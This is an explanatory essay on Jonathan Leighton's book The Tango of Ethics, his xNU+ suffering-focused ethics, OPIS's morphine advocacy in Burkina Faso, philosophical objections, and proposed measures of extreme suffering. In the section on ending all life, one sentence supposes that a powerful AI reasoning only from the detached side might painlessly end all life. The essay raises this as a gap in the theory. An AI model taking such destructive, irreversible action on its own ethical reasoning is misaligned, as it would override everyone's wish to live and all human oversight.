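# Jonathan Leighton's The Tango of Ethics and the case for putting the prevention of intense suffering first

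## The book, its author and his organisation

*The Tango of Ethics: Intuition, Rationality and the Prevention of Suffering* is a book of moral philosophy by Jonathan Leighton, published by Imprint Academic in 2023. Leighton trained as a molecular biologist and founded and runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a small advocacy group in Switzerland. He argues that suffering, above all unbearable suffering, calls for action in a way that a lack of happiness does not. He also holds that people want to live, to care for those close to them and to find meaning in life, and that an ethics which ignores those wishes will not work, even for preventing suffering. Much of the book's difficulty comes from maintaining both claims.

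Leighton challenges assumptions that he thinks people rarely examine. The publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, mentions an "existence bias", roughly the inclination to treat continued existence as good in itself. Leighton also belongs to the circle around effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and says the book grew out of about ten years of contact with its members. He objects to a method common among them, which adds happiness and suffering into a single sum so that enough happiness cancels out the suffering. In an interview with the podcast Sentientism, *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he traced this method to a "desire to put everything onto the same numerical scale".

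That sum comes from classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness (H) minus total suffering (S), the higher the better. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight. Some rank outcomes by S alone, the lower the better, while those with milder views multiply S by some factor greater than one before subtracting it from H. Suppose one future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and another holds 500 of happiness and no suffering. A classical utilitarian prefers the first, by 900 to 500. Anyone who counts only suffering prefers the second, and so does anyone who counts each unit of suffering ten times over (0 against 500). Leighton's own version, which he calls xNU+, is a form of negative utilitarianism, but he distrusts both the units and the weights used in these sums. He thinks the wish for happiness and the need to relieve suffering exist on different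 levels.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as jonleighton, Leighton describes suffering as being in an unpleasant state and wanting to be free of it, so a pain that someone does not mind having would not count. He defines extreme suffering as suffering so bad that, while it lasts, giving up one's life seems preferable, and he puts it at about 9 and above on a scale from 0 to 10. The words "while it lasts" matter because a person can find an hour unbearable and be glad the next day to be alive. OPIS uses "intense suffering" more broadly, for anything from about 7 upward.

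### The author

Leighton comes from Montreal. According to the author's note at the bookseller billigbuch.ch, he took a first degree at Harvard and a doctorate at the University of Basel, did research on the molecular basis of smell, and has also worked in communications for global health and biotechnology. He told Sentientism that his father was a physicist and that he grew up seeing the world as entirely physical. In ethics he tries to avoid the words "ought" and "should" and to start from what one can truthfully say about experiences. He relies most on the statement that some experiences carry an urgency to change them and others do not.

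Leighton's two-sided position predates *The Tango of Ethics*. His first book, *The Battle for Compassion: Ethics in an Apathetic Universe*, came out in 2011. "The Battle for Compassion", a notice about it on the discussion site LessWrong, summed up its view as "negative utilitarianism plus", meaning negative utilitarianism that still values existence. A commenter replied that a view with any positive values in it is no longer negative utilitarianism. The objection remains relevant because Leighton kept a positive value in his later view.

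That first book also dealt with animal suffering, though Leighton had not yet given up animal products when he wrote it. He went vegetarian and then vegan after some effective altruists asked him about it, and has since wondered why he took so long. He founded OPIS in 2016, published *The Tango of Ethics* in 2023, and in 2025 wrote *Compassionate Governance*, OPIS's guide to how governments might put the prevention of suffering first.

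### The tango

The tango in the title is between two sides of the same person. In the publisher's synopsis, one is an intuitive human being who wants to thrive and lead a meaningful life, and the other is a detached, rational agent who wants unbearable suffering not to occur. A man who has written a book about animal suffering and still eats cheese is a fair example of this conflict.

According to the contents list, the chapter on ethical conflicts begins with the choice between helping those closest to us and helping strangers. A parent might have saved a few hundred euros for a daughter's piano lessons, when the same money could go towards morphine for people dying of cancer in a country whose hospitals have almost none. A detached reasoner would easily choose the morphine, because nobody is in agony for lack of a piano lesson. OPIS holds that, seen objectively, there is an equivalent need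 to help any being who is suffering intensely, however natural it is to feel more for those close to us. But the parent would think it a poor sort of love to give their daughter no more weight than a stranger.

Leighton adds to the reasoner's case in the Sentientism interview. He believes that a lasting self, separate from other selves, is an illusion, and that anyone who understands this will care about suffering wherever it occurs. But he grants in the same interview that people draw much of the meaning in their lives from seeing themselves as separate, lasting individuals.

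In OPIS's online excerpt from *The Tango of Ethics*, four pages of the last chapter, Leighton explains why strict utilitarian reasoning should not override people's intuitions. It would make the world seem absurd to them. Thwarting their intuitions would also cause frustration and a sense of injustice, which are themselves forms of suffering and can lead to far worse if they end in conflict. A parent who gives up the lesson money under moral orders may give once and never again. But letting intuition override the reasoning would breach the one commitment Leighton treats as fixed, "that existence does not justify extreme suffering". He holds to this even though people who already exist, and so have no choice but to dance, may enjoy some of the beauty of the dance.

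On this account, intuition and reason are less equal partners than the tango metaphor suggests. Intuitions count largely because ignoring them causes suffering, which is already what the reasoning side is concerned with. The metaphor also doesn't show how a parent should weigh paying for piano lessons against paying for morphine. Leighton concedes that a tango may look like a reluctance to take a clear position, and replies by pointing to the commitment about extreme suffering. That commitment rules out one kind of justification for agony, but the parent still has to decide how much to give.

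Judging by the contents list, the book's 14 chapters move from theory through cases to policy. Leighton begins with intuition, rationality and the standard moral theories (chapters 1 to 3), then turns to experience, value, measuring suffering and setting priorities (4 to 7). Chapters 8 to 10 cover personal identity, people's complicated dealings with suffering, and existence itself, including why non-existence is not bad. In chapter 11 he assembles xNU+ and answers common objections to negative utilitarianism. Chapter 12 covers the causes of intense suffering in humans, farmed and wild animals, insects and possibly machines. Chapter 13 covers conflicts ranging from war and animal experiments to assisted suicide and eating oysters. In the last chapter he proposes a new suffering metric for health economics and blueprints for government, and considers how to embed his ethics in artificial general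 intelligence (AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can).

### OPIS, from morphine to government

OPIS, which calls itself a "think-and-do tank", has its seat in Geneva and relies on private donations. Its statutes, quoted in *World Governance Approaches to Suffering* (Partners for a Global Management of Suffering, 2024), commit it to preventing the intense suffering of as many individuals as possible with the means available, and to counting equal intensities of suffering equally, whatever the species. These commitments reflect little of the intuitive side of the book's ethics, but OPIS's work has been more mixed. OPIS believes that money often does the most good when it goes to animals, because so many of them suffer on factory farms, yet its first initiatives were about human pain. It defends this mixture as pragmatic, because people will have to address their own suffering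 too.

Access to morphine was one of those first causes. In March 2018 OPIS and International Doctors for Healthier Drug Policies held an event on the subject at the United Nations Human Rights Council in Geneva. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Ending the Agony* (2018) includes video clips of the event, for which Leighton (2018) wrote a guide with the same title. Then a request came from Martin Lankoandé, an anaesthesiologist in Burkina Faso who had founded Hospice Burkina in 2017 to promote palliative care, which relieves the pain and distress of serious illness. He wanted a national conference that would bring together everyone with a say in the matter.

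Lankoandé, Ouédroago and colleagues (2021), in *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso*, report that the Ministry of Health turned down their request for money and that an online appeal with OPIS raised €10,000 instead. Leighton, Lankoandé and Merriman, in *The Initiative to launch Palliative Care in Burkina Faso*, add that they made the case in a document to the ministry, which then agreed to support the plan. Lankoandé's past work with the new minister helped. About 100 people attended a conference in Ouagadougou on 2 and 3 December 2019. The day before, a few of them had visited two cancer patients at home. One patient, Mamadou, lay in bed in agony, although he was better off than most people in the country, and died a week later. At the conference, the minister, Léonie Claudine Lougué, promised to carry out the recommendations.

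Those recommendations were broad because morphine reaches a dying patient only after many steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the patient without it. Leighton and colleagues describe these steps. A law has to guarantee the right to pain relief, and regulators have to relax limits on doses, the length of prescriptions and who may write them. Someone must import the morphine and turn it into a liquid that patients can swallow. Local pharmacies can do this while demand is low, and a central plant can do it later. There are too few doctors, so trained nurses need permission to prescribe. Patients and doctors also need to learn that people who take oral morphine for severe pain do not become addicted.

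OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief*, written the week after the conference, said the event had achieved its objectives. By 2021, after delays from the pandemic, Lankoandé and colleagues could point to a ministry order for 5 kg of morphine powder, a bill on the right to palliative care before the National Assembly, new teaching modules and the first services in the capital. They still lacked a national strategy and a contact point inside the ministry, whose leadership changed so often that they had to keep restarting their advocacy. This account comes from OPIS's partner, so it is better evidence of the fundraising and the conference than of lasting results.

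Two later accounts from outside the partnership are sobering. In late 2024 Ramsey, in *It's a Start!*, reported on another Burkinabè project, coordinated by the physician Eric Some. Some had trained 33 people in basic palliative care, instead of the planned 15. He had also faced a "revolving door" of health ministers, and public hospitals that had morphine but could not or would not share it. He concluded that the public sector was not ready and that palliative care would have to begin in private clinics. APCA (2026), the African Palliative Care Association's atlas for 2025, counts six specialised services in Burkina Faso, up from none in 2017. (Ramsey calls Some's clinic the country's only provider, which is hard to reconcile with the atlas's count.) The atlas does not include Burkina Faso among the ten countries with a stand-alone national plan, the six preparing one, or the 26 with a palliative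 care authority in the health ministry, or in its list of palliative care laws. Oral morphine is available in 30% or more of urban primary care centres only in Mauritius, Rwanda, Uganda, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia.

OPIS now describes the affair carefully, as a successful collaboration that led to "the launch of a process" towards a national programme with access to morphine. The evidence supports that description but does not show a working national programme. The growth from none to six services is weak evidence of the conference's effect, since French-speaking African countries as a group tripled their services over the same years and neighbouring Benin went from two to eleven. Leighton told the delegates in 2019 that the final measure of success would be the number of patients spared pain, but none of these accounts gives that number.

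OPIS also says that one of its partnerships led Health Canada to give its first permission for a patient with cluster headaches, an excruciating condition, to use psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in certain mushrooms. OPIS is the only source for this claim.

nil, who created the entry on OPIS in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a group that has mostly campaigned for access to medication. That is now out of date. Leighton explained the change to Sentientism as a matter of reach: whoever wants to affect as much future suffering as possible has to spread the underlying ethics and bring compassion into politics. By late 2023 his team was at work on the guide that became *Compassionate Governance*, and OPIS now calls the promotion of such principles its primary focus. Burkina Faso lends the move some support, since a campaign that depends on one sympathetic minister can stall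 when she leaves. But the effect of a principle of government is a good deal harder to check than the arrival of a shipment of morphine.

### Reception

Three academics and writers endorsed *The Tango of Ethics* for its publisher. Endorsements are promotional, and two of these come from writers with a stake in the subject. Magnus Vinding, who praised Leighton's "radical yet pragmatic path", co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, which defends a similar outlook. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, called the book well-researched and its topic the most important in the universe. Independent reviews are hard to find. The Sentientism interview is long and often probing, but its host shares Leighton's concern for all sentient beings.

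The endorsement with the most philosophical weight is from Roger Crisp, Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford. Crisp wrote that nearly everyone should "attach much greater weight to the prevention of severe suffering", and that the book offers many "highly suggestive" arguments for this. A classical utilitarian who thinks the world neglects agony could agree. Crisp did not endorse Leighton's stronger claim that no amount of bliss formally balances extreme suffering.

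## The philosophical argument and its critics

Leighton's argument starts from experience. Without subjective experience, he told Sentientism, "there's nothing for anything to matter to". In steps, it runs:

1. Only subjective experience matters in itself.
2. Suffering contains an urgency to change it.
3. An absence of happiness contains no such urgency.
4. So no amount of bliss can cancel extreme suffering.

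Wanting the pain to stop is part of being in pain, so someone with a kidney stone doesn't need a moral theory to want it gone. For the third step, Leighton pictures a barren, rocky planet in a distant solar system. People elsewhere may long to fill it with life, but there is nobody on the planet to miss anything. He adds that filling the universe with blissful beings could be delayed indefinitely without harming anyone, whereas a person screaming in agony cannot wait. Knutsson and Vinding make a similar point in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics: people use the word "emergency" for severe suffering and other major harms, but hardly ever for a missed chance of more pleasure.

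Belief in some asymmetry of this kind is old, and the Center for Reducing Suffering counts Epicurus, Schopenhauer, G. E. Moore and Karl Popper among its defenders. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects a version about creating new people. In a passage quoted in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, he asks why, if it is bad to create a life of suffering, it should not be good to create a flourishing one. He thinks any argument for the first claim would also support the second. But Leighton's argument from urgency supports only the first, because a miserable child will want its misery to end, while a happy child who is never born will not want anything.

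The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. A hiker puts up with two days of blisters for a view she could have lived without. Only relieving the blisters was urgent, yet she thinks the trip was worth it. A classical utilitarian can therefore accept the first three steps and still hold that happiness has some weight, though it is never urgent. To rule this out, Leighton needs the further premise that only urgent things count. He comes close to stating it in OPIS's *From Ethics to Action*, the excerpt from the book's last chapter, where he says that everything that matters ethically, in the sense of there being an inherent urgency to change it, comes down to suffering. If "matters" means "is urgent", then happiness doesn't matter by definition, and the classical utilitarian will reply that they meant something else by the word.

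The premises also imply more than Leighton wants. He limits his conclusion to extreme suffering, but nothing in steps 2 and 3 sets that limit, and even a toothache is slightly urgent. Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who finds it absurd that negative utilitarians would rather bring about nothing than a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache.

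### Urgency without an "ought"

Leighton wants to get this far without telling anyone what they ought to do. He knows the old problem that a description of how things are doesn't by itself establish how to act, and in the interview he says he is not even trying to bridge this gap between "is" and "ought". He also rejects moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. He is confident in calling states good or bad, but thinks people are on "shakier ground" when they judge actions.

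The word "urgency" makes it hard for Leighton to keep avoiding "ought". A woman with a cluster headache wants the pain to stop, and an indifferent neighbour can agree that she does and still not help. If her urgency also gives the neighbour a reason to help, the word reintroduces an "ought". Leighton needs this stronger meaning because he addresses his priorities to governments and donors who are not themselves in pain.

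Some of Leighton's allies openly accept the "ought". Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) devotes a chapter to a moral realist case for minimising extreme suffering. A realist has to defend the existence of moral facts, but can then say directly that agony gives everyone a reason to act. Leighton instead grounds his ethics in rationality and compassion. Compassion alone moves only people who already feel it, so he argues that compassion is rational, relying on a claim about what persons are.

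### The illusion of a separate self

Most people believe that each of them is one being, distinct from all others, who travels through life from birth to death. Leighton calls this view closed individualism and thinks it is an illusion. He prefers open individualism, which holds that we are all one, and empty individualism, which holds that there are only slices of consciousness, with no lasting owner. He regards these as two ways of looking at the same thing.

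Suppose a man learns that a surgeon will operate on him tomorrow without anaesthetic. He has a strong reason to prevent it. If no lasting self connects him with tomorrow's patient, that reason can't be that the agony will be his. It must be the agony itself, which gives him just as strong a reason to prevent the operation when the patient is a stranger.

The man could also draw the opposite conclusion and stop caring about what happens to him tomorrow. Few people facing an operation the next day could do this, but it isn't a logical mistake. The argument shows only that someone who rejects the idea of a lasting self, but still dreads their own future pain, has no deep reason to ignore a stranger's.

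The premise that persons are not really separate also causes trouble elsewhere in Leighton's ethics. He insists that accepting suffering for oneself and imposing it on others are "fundamentally different phenomena". He needs this distinction because otherwise a marathon runner who endures pain for a medal would be a model for torturing one person to give other people bliss. But the premise makes it unclear how the two cases differ.

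Open and empty individualism give opposite answers here, which is a reason not to treat them as equivalent. Under open individualism, everyone is one subject, so a child's agony and a billion other people's bliss belong to the same subject. Exchanging one for the other then looks like the runner's bargain on a larger scale, which is the result a classical utilitarian wants. Under empty individualism, there are only momentary subjects, so the runner in pain at the thirtieth kilometre is not the one who gets the medal, and every bargain imposes pain on somebody else. This protects the child, but it also makes a visit to the dentist look like hurting one person to benefit another.

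Leighton's best reply is probably to ask whether the person in pain accepts it while it lasts. The runner could stop but chooses not to, while a person in unbearable pain would give up almost anything to end it. Knutsson and Vinding give moral weight to whether victims consent and whether they judge that anything could make up for what they are going through. The reply also fits Leighton's definition of suffering, which leaves out pains that people do not mind. But it is then the sufferer's refusal that distinguishes the two cases, and the identity argument serves only to extend concern to strangers.

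### What xNU+ consists of

OPIS explains the name letter by letter. "U" stands for utilitarianism, only in the narrow sense of trying to have the greatest effect, without adding suffering and happiness together. "N" is for negative, the traditional label for a focus on suffering. The "x" restricts the priority to extreme or intense suffering and excludes pinpricks and occasional headaches. With the "+", OPIS acknowledges that people need and want happy, meaningful lives, and that a workable ethics has to give them room to thrive and accommodate some of their moral intuitions.

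These parts belong to two levels. On the detached level, everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, the worst suffering comes first, and happiness is not counted against it. The human level includes the wish to live, love for particular people and the reluctance to do harm. Someone can value creating happiness on the human level, but cannot use it to justify agony on the detached one. This partly answers the commenter on *'The Battle for Compassion'* who objected that negative utilitarianism cannot contain positive values, since xNU+ contains them but does not weigh them against suffering. The distinction doesn't settle what to do when the levels conflict.

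Three views are easy to confuse with xNU+. Strict negative utilitarians aim to minimise total suffering, including pinpricks. Defenders of a lexical threshold hold that no amount of happiness or lesser harm can outweigh suffering beyond a certain level. Prioritarians, whose view a University of Oxford (2011) lecture discusses, think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If relief for a torture victim counts a thousand times as much as an equal benefit for a contented person, giving that benefit to 1,001 contented people would still outweigh relieving the victim.

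| View | Can enough happiness make up for one person's agony? | Can enough headaches be worse than one person's agony? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | No | Yes |
| Lexical threshold view | No | No |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes |
| xNU+ | No | Agony has priority, but there is no common measure |

The last cell is vague because Leighton's position is vague. In the excerpt, he writes that the problem with aggregation leaves no adequate way to combine mild, moderate and severe suffering in one metric. Yet he does not want his proposed health measures to shift major resources away from patients who suffer moderately. A strict believer in a lexical threshold would have to support such a shift whenever it relieved more extreme suffering.

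### From torture to headaches

The spectrum objection challenges that vagueness. At stage 0, one person is tortured, with pain at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. At each further stage, the pain is a tenth of a point milder and a thousand times as many people feel it, so stage 1 has a thousand people at 9.9. By stage 80, the pain is down to 2, an ordinary headache, and 10²⁴⁰ people have one.

Each stage looks worse than the one before, because a barely noticeable relief for one sufferer doesn't make up for adding 999 new ones. If each stage is worse than its predecessor, and "worse than" is transitive, then stage 80 is worse than stage 0, and enough headaches are worse than a torture. Most people think that some amount of happiness would make up for a headache. If some vast amount would make up for all the headaches at stage 80, it would also make up for the torture, which is less bad.

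A defender of a sharp threshold has to reject one step in the sequence. If the threshold is 9, roughly where Leighton puts extreme suffering, they must reject the step from stage 10 (10³⁰ people at 9.0) to stage 11 (10³³ people at 8.9) and say that stage 11 is less bad. Worse, they must say that one person at 9.0 matters more than any number at 8.9. A doctor who believed this would treat a single patient at 9.0 rather than end pain of 8.9 across a whole continent.

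Someone could instead accept every step and deny that "worse than" carries over along the chain. They would then prefer stage 79 to stage 80, stage 78 to stage 79 and so on down to stage 0, yet prefer stage 80 to stage 0. A trader could charge them a small fee for each swap and bring them back to the stage where they started, with less money each time.

A subtler option is to cap how bad any number of equal pains can be. Suppose one torture counts as 10, more tortures bring the total closer to 100 without reaching it, and both figures halve at each milder stage. A thousand people at stage 1 then come to nearly 50, which is worse than one torture. A million people at stage 2 come to less than 25, so the defender denies that their pain is worse than that of the thousand at stage 1. Still, one person at stage 1 counts only as 5, which enough people at stage 2 can outweigh, so one person's pain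 is never worse than every possible number of pains one stage milder. By stage 4 the cap has dropped to 6.25, so no number of those pains is as bad as one torture.

This avoids the abrupt line, but a thousand tortures now count as about 99 instead of 10,000, so the thousandth victim adds almost nothing. That is awkward for an organisation whose statutes commit it to counting equal intensities of suffering equally.

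Leighton could decline to add up the stages. His section heading "Intensity vs. instances: the essence of uncertainty" suggests he considers the trade-off unsettled, and OPIS grants that firm conclusions often depend on intuitions or arbitrary decisions. This is candid, but someone with a fixed budget for pain relief still has to choose between stages 10 and 11.

### Gustafsson's two choices

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson raised a related objection in a 2022 draft, "Against Negative Utilitarianism". In outcome A, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else gets a century without pleasure or pain. If a pinprick counts as one unit of suffering and the century of torture as a trillion, then in a population of two trillion, A contains twice as much suffering as B. A negative utilitarian who adds up pains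 must therefore choose B.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Magnus Vinding points out that the objection assumes pinpricks add up to torture, which many suffering-focused thinkers deny. He cites Leighton's 2011 book, among other works, as an example. If the bliss is removed from A, so that everybody has a neutral century and then a minor pain, classical utilitarians must also choose the torture, given enough people. Vinding concludes that they reach the right answer in the original case by accident.

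He also offers his own case, a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a neutral century. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else gets 50 years of torture, 50 years of correspondingly intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. For a classical utilitarian, the 50 years of torture and the 50 years of pleasure cancel out, and with enough people the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture. The case shows that unlimited adding leads to ugly results on both sides, and it makes Leighton's view look better than its most common rival.

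Gustafsson gives a second example against views with a threshold. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person feels the briefest, mildest pain that still counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. Those who give severe pain absolute priority must choose the second outcome. Vinding replies that nearly every theory contains such a jump. Classical utilitarians, he says, hold that one barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral experiences. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because classical utilitarians don't consider neutral experiences bad in any number, while a century of nearly severe pain is plainly bad. Vinding's second reply, that a lexical view needs no sharp threshold, is better, though it brings back problems like those of the ceiling.

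### Whether some suffering is beyond offsetting

The claim that nothing can offset certain suffering is at least consistent. Each outcome can be described by two numbers, the first for people in extreme suffering and the second for the balance of everything else. The outcome with the lower first number is better, and the second number matters only in a tie. An outcome of (0, 5) therefore beats (1, 10 billion), and the ranking never runs in a circle. But it violates continuity, one of the four conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a rational chooser's preferences fit on a single numerical scale. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Someone who ranks outcomes by these pairs refuses every such gamble when only the terrible outcome contains agony,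 however small the chance. This makes the ranking nearly unusable in daily life, because even choosing an ice cream could change the risk of agony by one part in a trillion, and that difference would have to be settled before the flavour counted.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a similar conclusion follows from premises many people find plausible. In simplified form, the argument starts from a group of lives so terrible that no number of slightly bad lives would be worse. The second premise is that adding any number of happy lives to the world makes things worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. Since the terrible lives are worse than those slightly bad ones, adding the terrible lives with the happy ones instead must be worse still. No amount of well-being therefore compensates for the terrible lives. Mogensen considers whether to accept this result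 or give up a premise. The first premise is an obvious one to give up, since the spectrum objection attacks it directly.

A more recent essay, Alexander's *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, replies to Aaron Bergman's argument that a self-interested person would refuse extreme suffering whatever the reward. Alexander argues that defenders of a threshold face a dilemma. If the threshold applies to intensity, a mugger can exploit a defender by threatening one person with extreme suffering unless the defender inflicts barely less extreme suffering on a million others. The mugger can then demand the same for ten more people, and ten more again, and the defender never has a reason to stop. If the threshold applies instead to total suffering, to which lesser pains contribute, a trivial pain can push the total over it. Whether it is good for someone to accept a poke with a paperclip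 in exchange for ice cream could then depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

Bergman replied below the essay that "barely less extreme" begs the question. Suffering just outside the extreme range may feel utterly different from suffering inside it, and agony can keep getting milder without ever leaving the range. Similarly, if you start at 1 and subtract a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, you never fall below one half, let alone reach 0.2. But this works only because the steps keep shrinking. Scalding water cools to lukewarm in a few hundred equal steps of a tenth of a degree. If the threshold is real and sharp, one of those steps must separate pain that nothing can offset from pain that something can. Bergman's reply depends on experience containing such a break, and so far he has supported that only with an analogy.

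None of this makes it acceptable to torture someone to create bliss. A person could believe that it takes trillions of years of bliss to offset a minute of agony. They would disagree with Leighton that no amount of bliss can ever offset it, but would agree with him on nearly every practical question.

### Ending all life

If a lifeless planet has no problem and a living one is full of agony, someone who could end all life instantly and painlessly would seem to have good reason to do it. The website Socrethics calls this the most common objection to negative utilitarianism. Knutsson and Vinding reply that it applies to fewer views than people suppose, since one can deny that happiness has positive value and still think it wrong to kill. Classical utilitarians also face a version of the objection if they expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

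Leighton accepts part of the charge. In the Sentientism interview, he calls it an "entirely valid perspective" that nobody aware of the suffering involved would willingly have created this world. But he says that people are already here and that his view doesn't oblige them to take "destructive steps". They are free to protect life, look for meaning and try to build a flourishing future with less agony.

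Leighton's reply to the world-destruction objection is incomplete as a principle. His main reason for respecting intuitions is that thwarting them causes suffering. This counts against almost any real act of destruction, but not against the imagined case in which everyone vanishes at once, because nobody would be left to feel frustrated or wronged. He could respond that he doesn't issue "oughts", so nothing he says implies a duty to destroy the world, but then nothing he says implies a duty to relieve a cancer patient's pain either.

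Others have added the missing protection to the theory. Socrethics mentions philosophers who add human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, recognizes two basic needs, avoiding suffering and governing oneself, so killing people who want to live goes against something that matters in its own right. Leighton could also treat the wish to live as mattering in its own right, but he would have to give up the claim that everything of ethical importance comes down to suffering.

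As it stands, the "+" is mostly a practical concession. OPIS's explanation suggests this, since it makes room for these wishes so that people can be effective agents of change. Ajantaival (2021), in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, gives similar advice without a "+", arguing that enjoyment and other pursuits are often necessary for reducing suffering. The concession is strong for people as they are, because nobody can end all life painlessly and any attempt would cause enormous agony. It would not restrain an agent that had the means to do so painlessly and reasoned only from the detached side, as a powerful AI might.

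## Surveys and estimates of extreme suffering

A health ministry that wanted to put the worst suffering first would need to know how much of it there is and who experiences it. Leighton thinks the usual health statistics can't provide this information because they measure the wrong things, so OPIS has begun to measure suffering directly.

### The trouble with QALYs and DALYs

Health economists rely mainly on two measures. The QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses it to judge treatments. The DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, measures loss. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, after multiplying the latter by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The World Health Organization and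 the Global Burden of Disease study, the main international tally of illness, both use DALYs.

In the book excerpt published by OPIS, Leighton objects that QALYs and DALYs both reflect an intuition in favour of preserving life, and that neither is a measure of suffering itself. Someone who maximises QALYs will save a 40-year-old before a 60-year-old, and an athlete before a diabetic of the same age. If a patient kills herself to escape her pain and her suicide is attributed to her illness, the years of life she lost may affect the DALY count more than her suffering does.

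He also objects to adding up QALYs across a population. If a terrible chronic illness lowers quality of life to 0.4, three people with the illness have 1.2 QALYs a year between them, more than the 1.0 of one healthy person, so a planner maximizing QALYs would prefer the three sufferers. Leighton concedes that this may be "more of a theoretical criticism than one based on common usage". Health services use QALYs to compare treatments for existing patients, and nobody proposes creating sick people to raise the total. Economists can also give a state worse than death a negative value. At −0.4 each, the three lives would total −1.2 and the paradox would disappear, though the methods for setting negative values are still rough.

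His complaint about disability weights matters more in practice. Average weights level off at about 0.6 or 0.7 even for some of the most disabling conditions, and researchers set them by asking healthy people to compare illnesses they don't have. Sharma, Donaldson and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute noticed that the weight for terminal cancer falls only from 0.569 without pain relief to 0.540 with it. On these figures, a year of pain relief averts 0.029 DALYs, so about 34 patients would need a year of relief to match one additional year of healthy life. That is hard to reconcile with what OPIS and its partners saw at patients' bedsides in Burkina Faso.

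Giving a rare condition a higher disability weight adds little to its total burden. Cluster headache, which causes attacks of excruciating pain around one eye, is an example. The Global Burden of Disease study leaves it out. According to *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*, the three types of headache included, out of more than 200, account for almost all of the impact of headache on population health. Mario Peres, president-elect of the International Headache Society, has suggested adding cluster headache with a weight of 0.70, close to the highest in use. Patients spend roughly 74,200 person-years in attacks each year, by an estimate discussed below, so the condition would account for about 52,000 DALYs, compared with 43 million for migraine.

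The WELLBY, a newer measure, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Leighton calls it a step in the right direction because it focuses on people's own wellbeing. But it counts a rise from 2 to 3 as much as a rise from 8 to 9, and he doubts that rating one's life satisfaction can capture agony at all.

### Two measures of suffering

Leighton's alternative builds on a proposal by the Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief for a suffering-adjusted life year. He would drop the years lost to early death, since the dead don't suffer, and keep the years people live with suffering. He also wants to measure Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS), which covers time at about 7 or above on a 0–10 scale, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES), which covers time at about 9 or above. Someone who spends 60 days of the year at 7 or 8 and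 five at 9 or 10 has 0.18 YLSS (65 days) and 5 DLES. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because both include the five worst days.

He keeps them separate because a single total requires weighting different intensities against each other, and nobody knows the right weights. Alfredo Parra, a researcher who has used both measures, compared cluster headaches with migraine. Cluster headaches came out as the larger burden only if each point on the pain scale was about six times as bad as the point below. If he ignored all pain below 7, a factor of roughly two was enough. Parra acknowledges that he chose six because it produces this result. A separate count of extreme days doesn't need such a factor. Counting in days also helps because an hour of agony every day for a month is 1.25 days but only 0.003 years, which most tables would round to zero.

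The DLES has a sharp cutoff at 9, so the spectrum objection applies to this statistic too. The objection is less serious here because Leighton wants the DLES to be used alongside the other figures, not to replace them.

Health researchers already count days of suffering. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (2024) describes serious health-related suffering, a measure developed by the Lancet Commission. The commission estimated that in 2015 over 61 million people experienced at least 6 billion days of it, or about 98 days each. The estimate covers only life-limiting and life-threatening conditions, so it leaves out most people with cluster headaches and everyone whose suffering comes from loneliness.

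### The OPIS pilot survey

To get figures for a wider range of conditions, OPIS ran an online survey from September 2024 to March 2025 as a pilot for a larger study, and 485 people responded. Respondents went through a list of over 110 diseases, conditions and experiences and marked all that had ever caused them significant suffering. They then chose one to three that had caused some of the worst suffering and estimated how long, over a one-year period, they had suffered at 4 and above, 7 and above, and 9 and above.

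These ranges are nested, so an hour at 9 also counts toward the ranges that start at 7 and 4. Someone who reports 100, 40 and 10 hours has had 60 hours of moderate suffering, 30 of severe but not extreme suffering, and 10 of extreme suffering. OPIS excluded incomplete answers and inconsistent ones, such as reports of more hours in the range starting at 9 than in the one starting at 7, which left 595. Respondents also rated their current suffering, physical pain, happiness and life satisfaction.

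| Condition | Had ever experienced it | Usable answers on duration | Extreme days a year, as remembered | At 9–10 when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinnitus | 101 | 13 | 119 | 2 of 9 |
| Cluster headaches | 80 | 45 | 112 | 4 of 42 |
| Loneliness | 230 | 9 | 90 | 0 of 7 |
| Depression | 302 | 72 | 25 | 1 of 61 |

The last column covers people who still had the condition and had listed it first.

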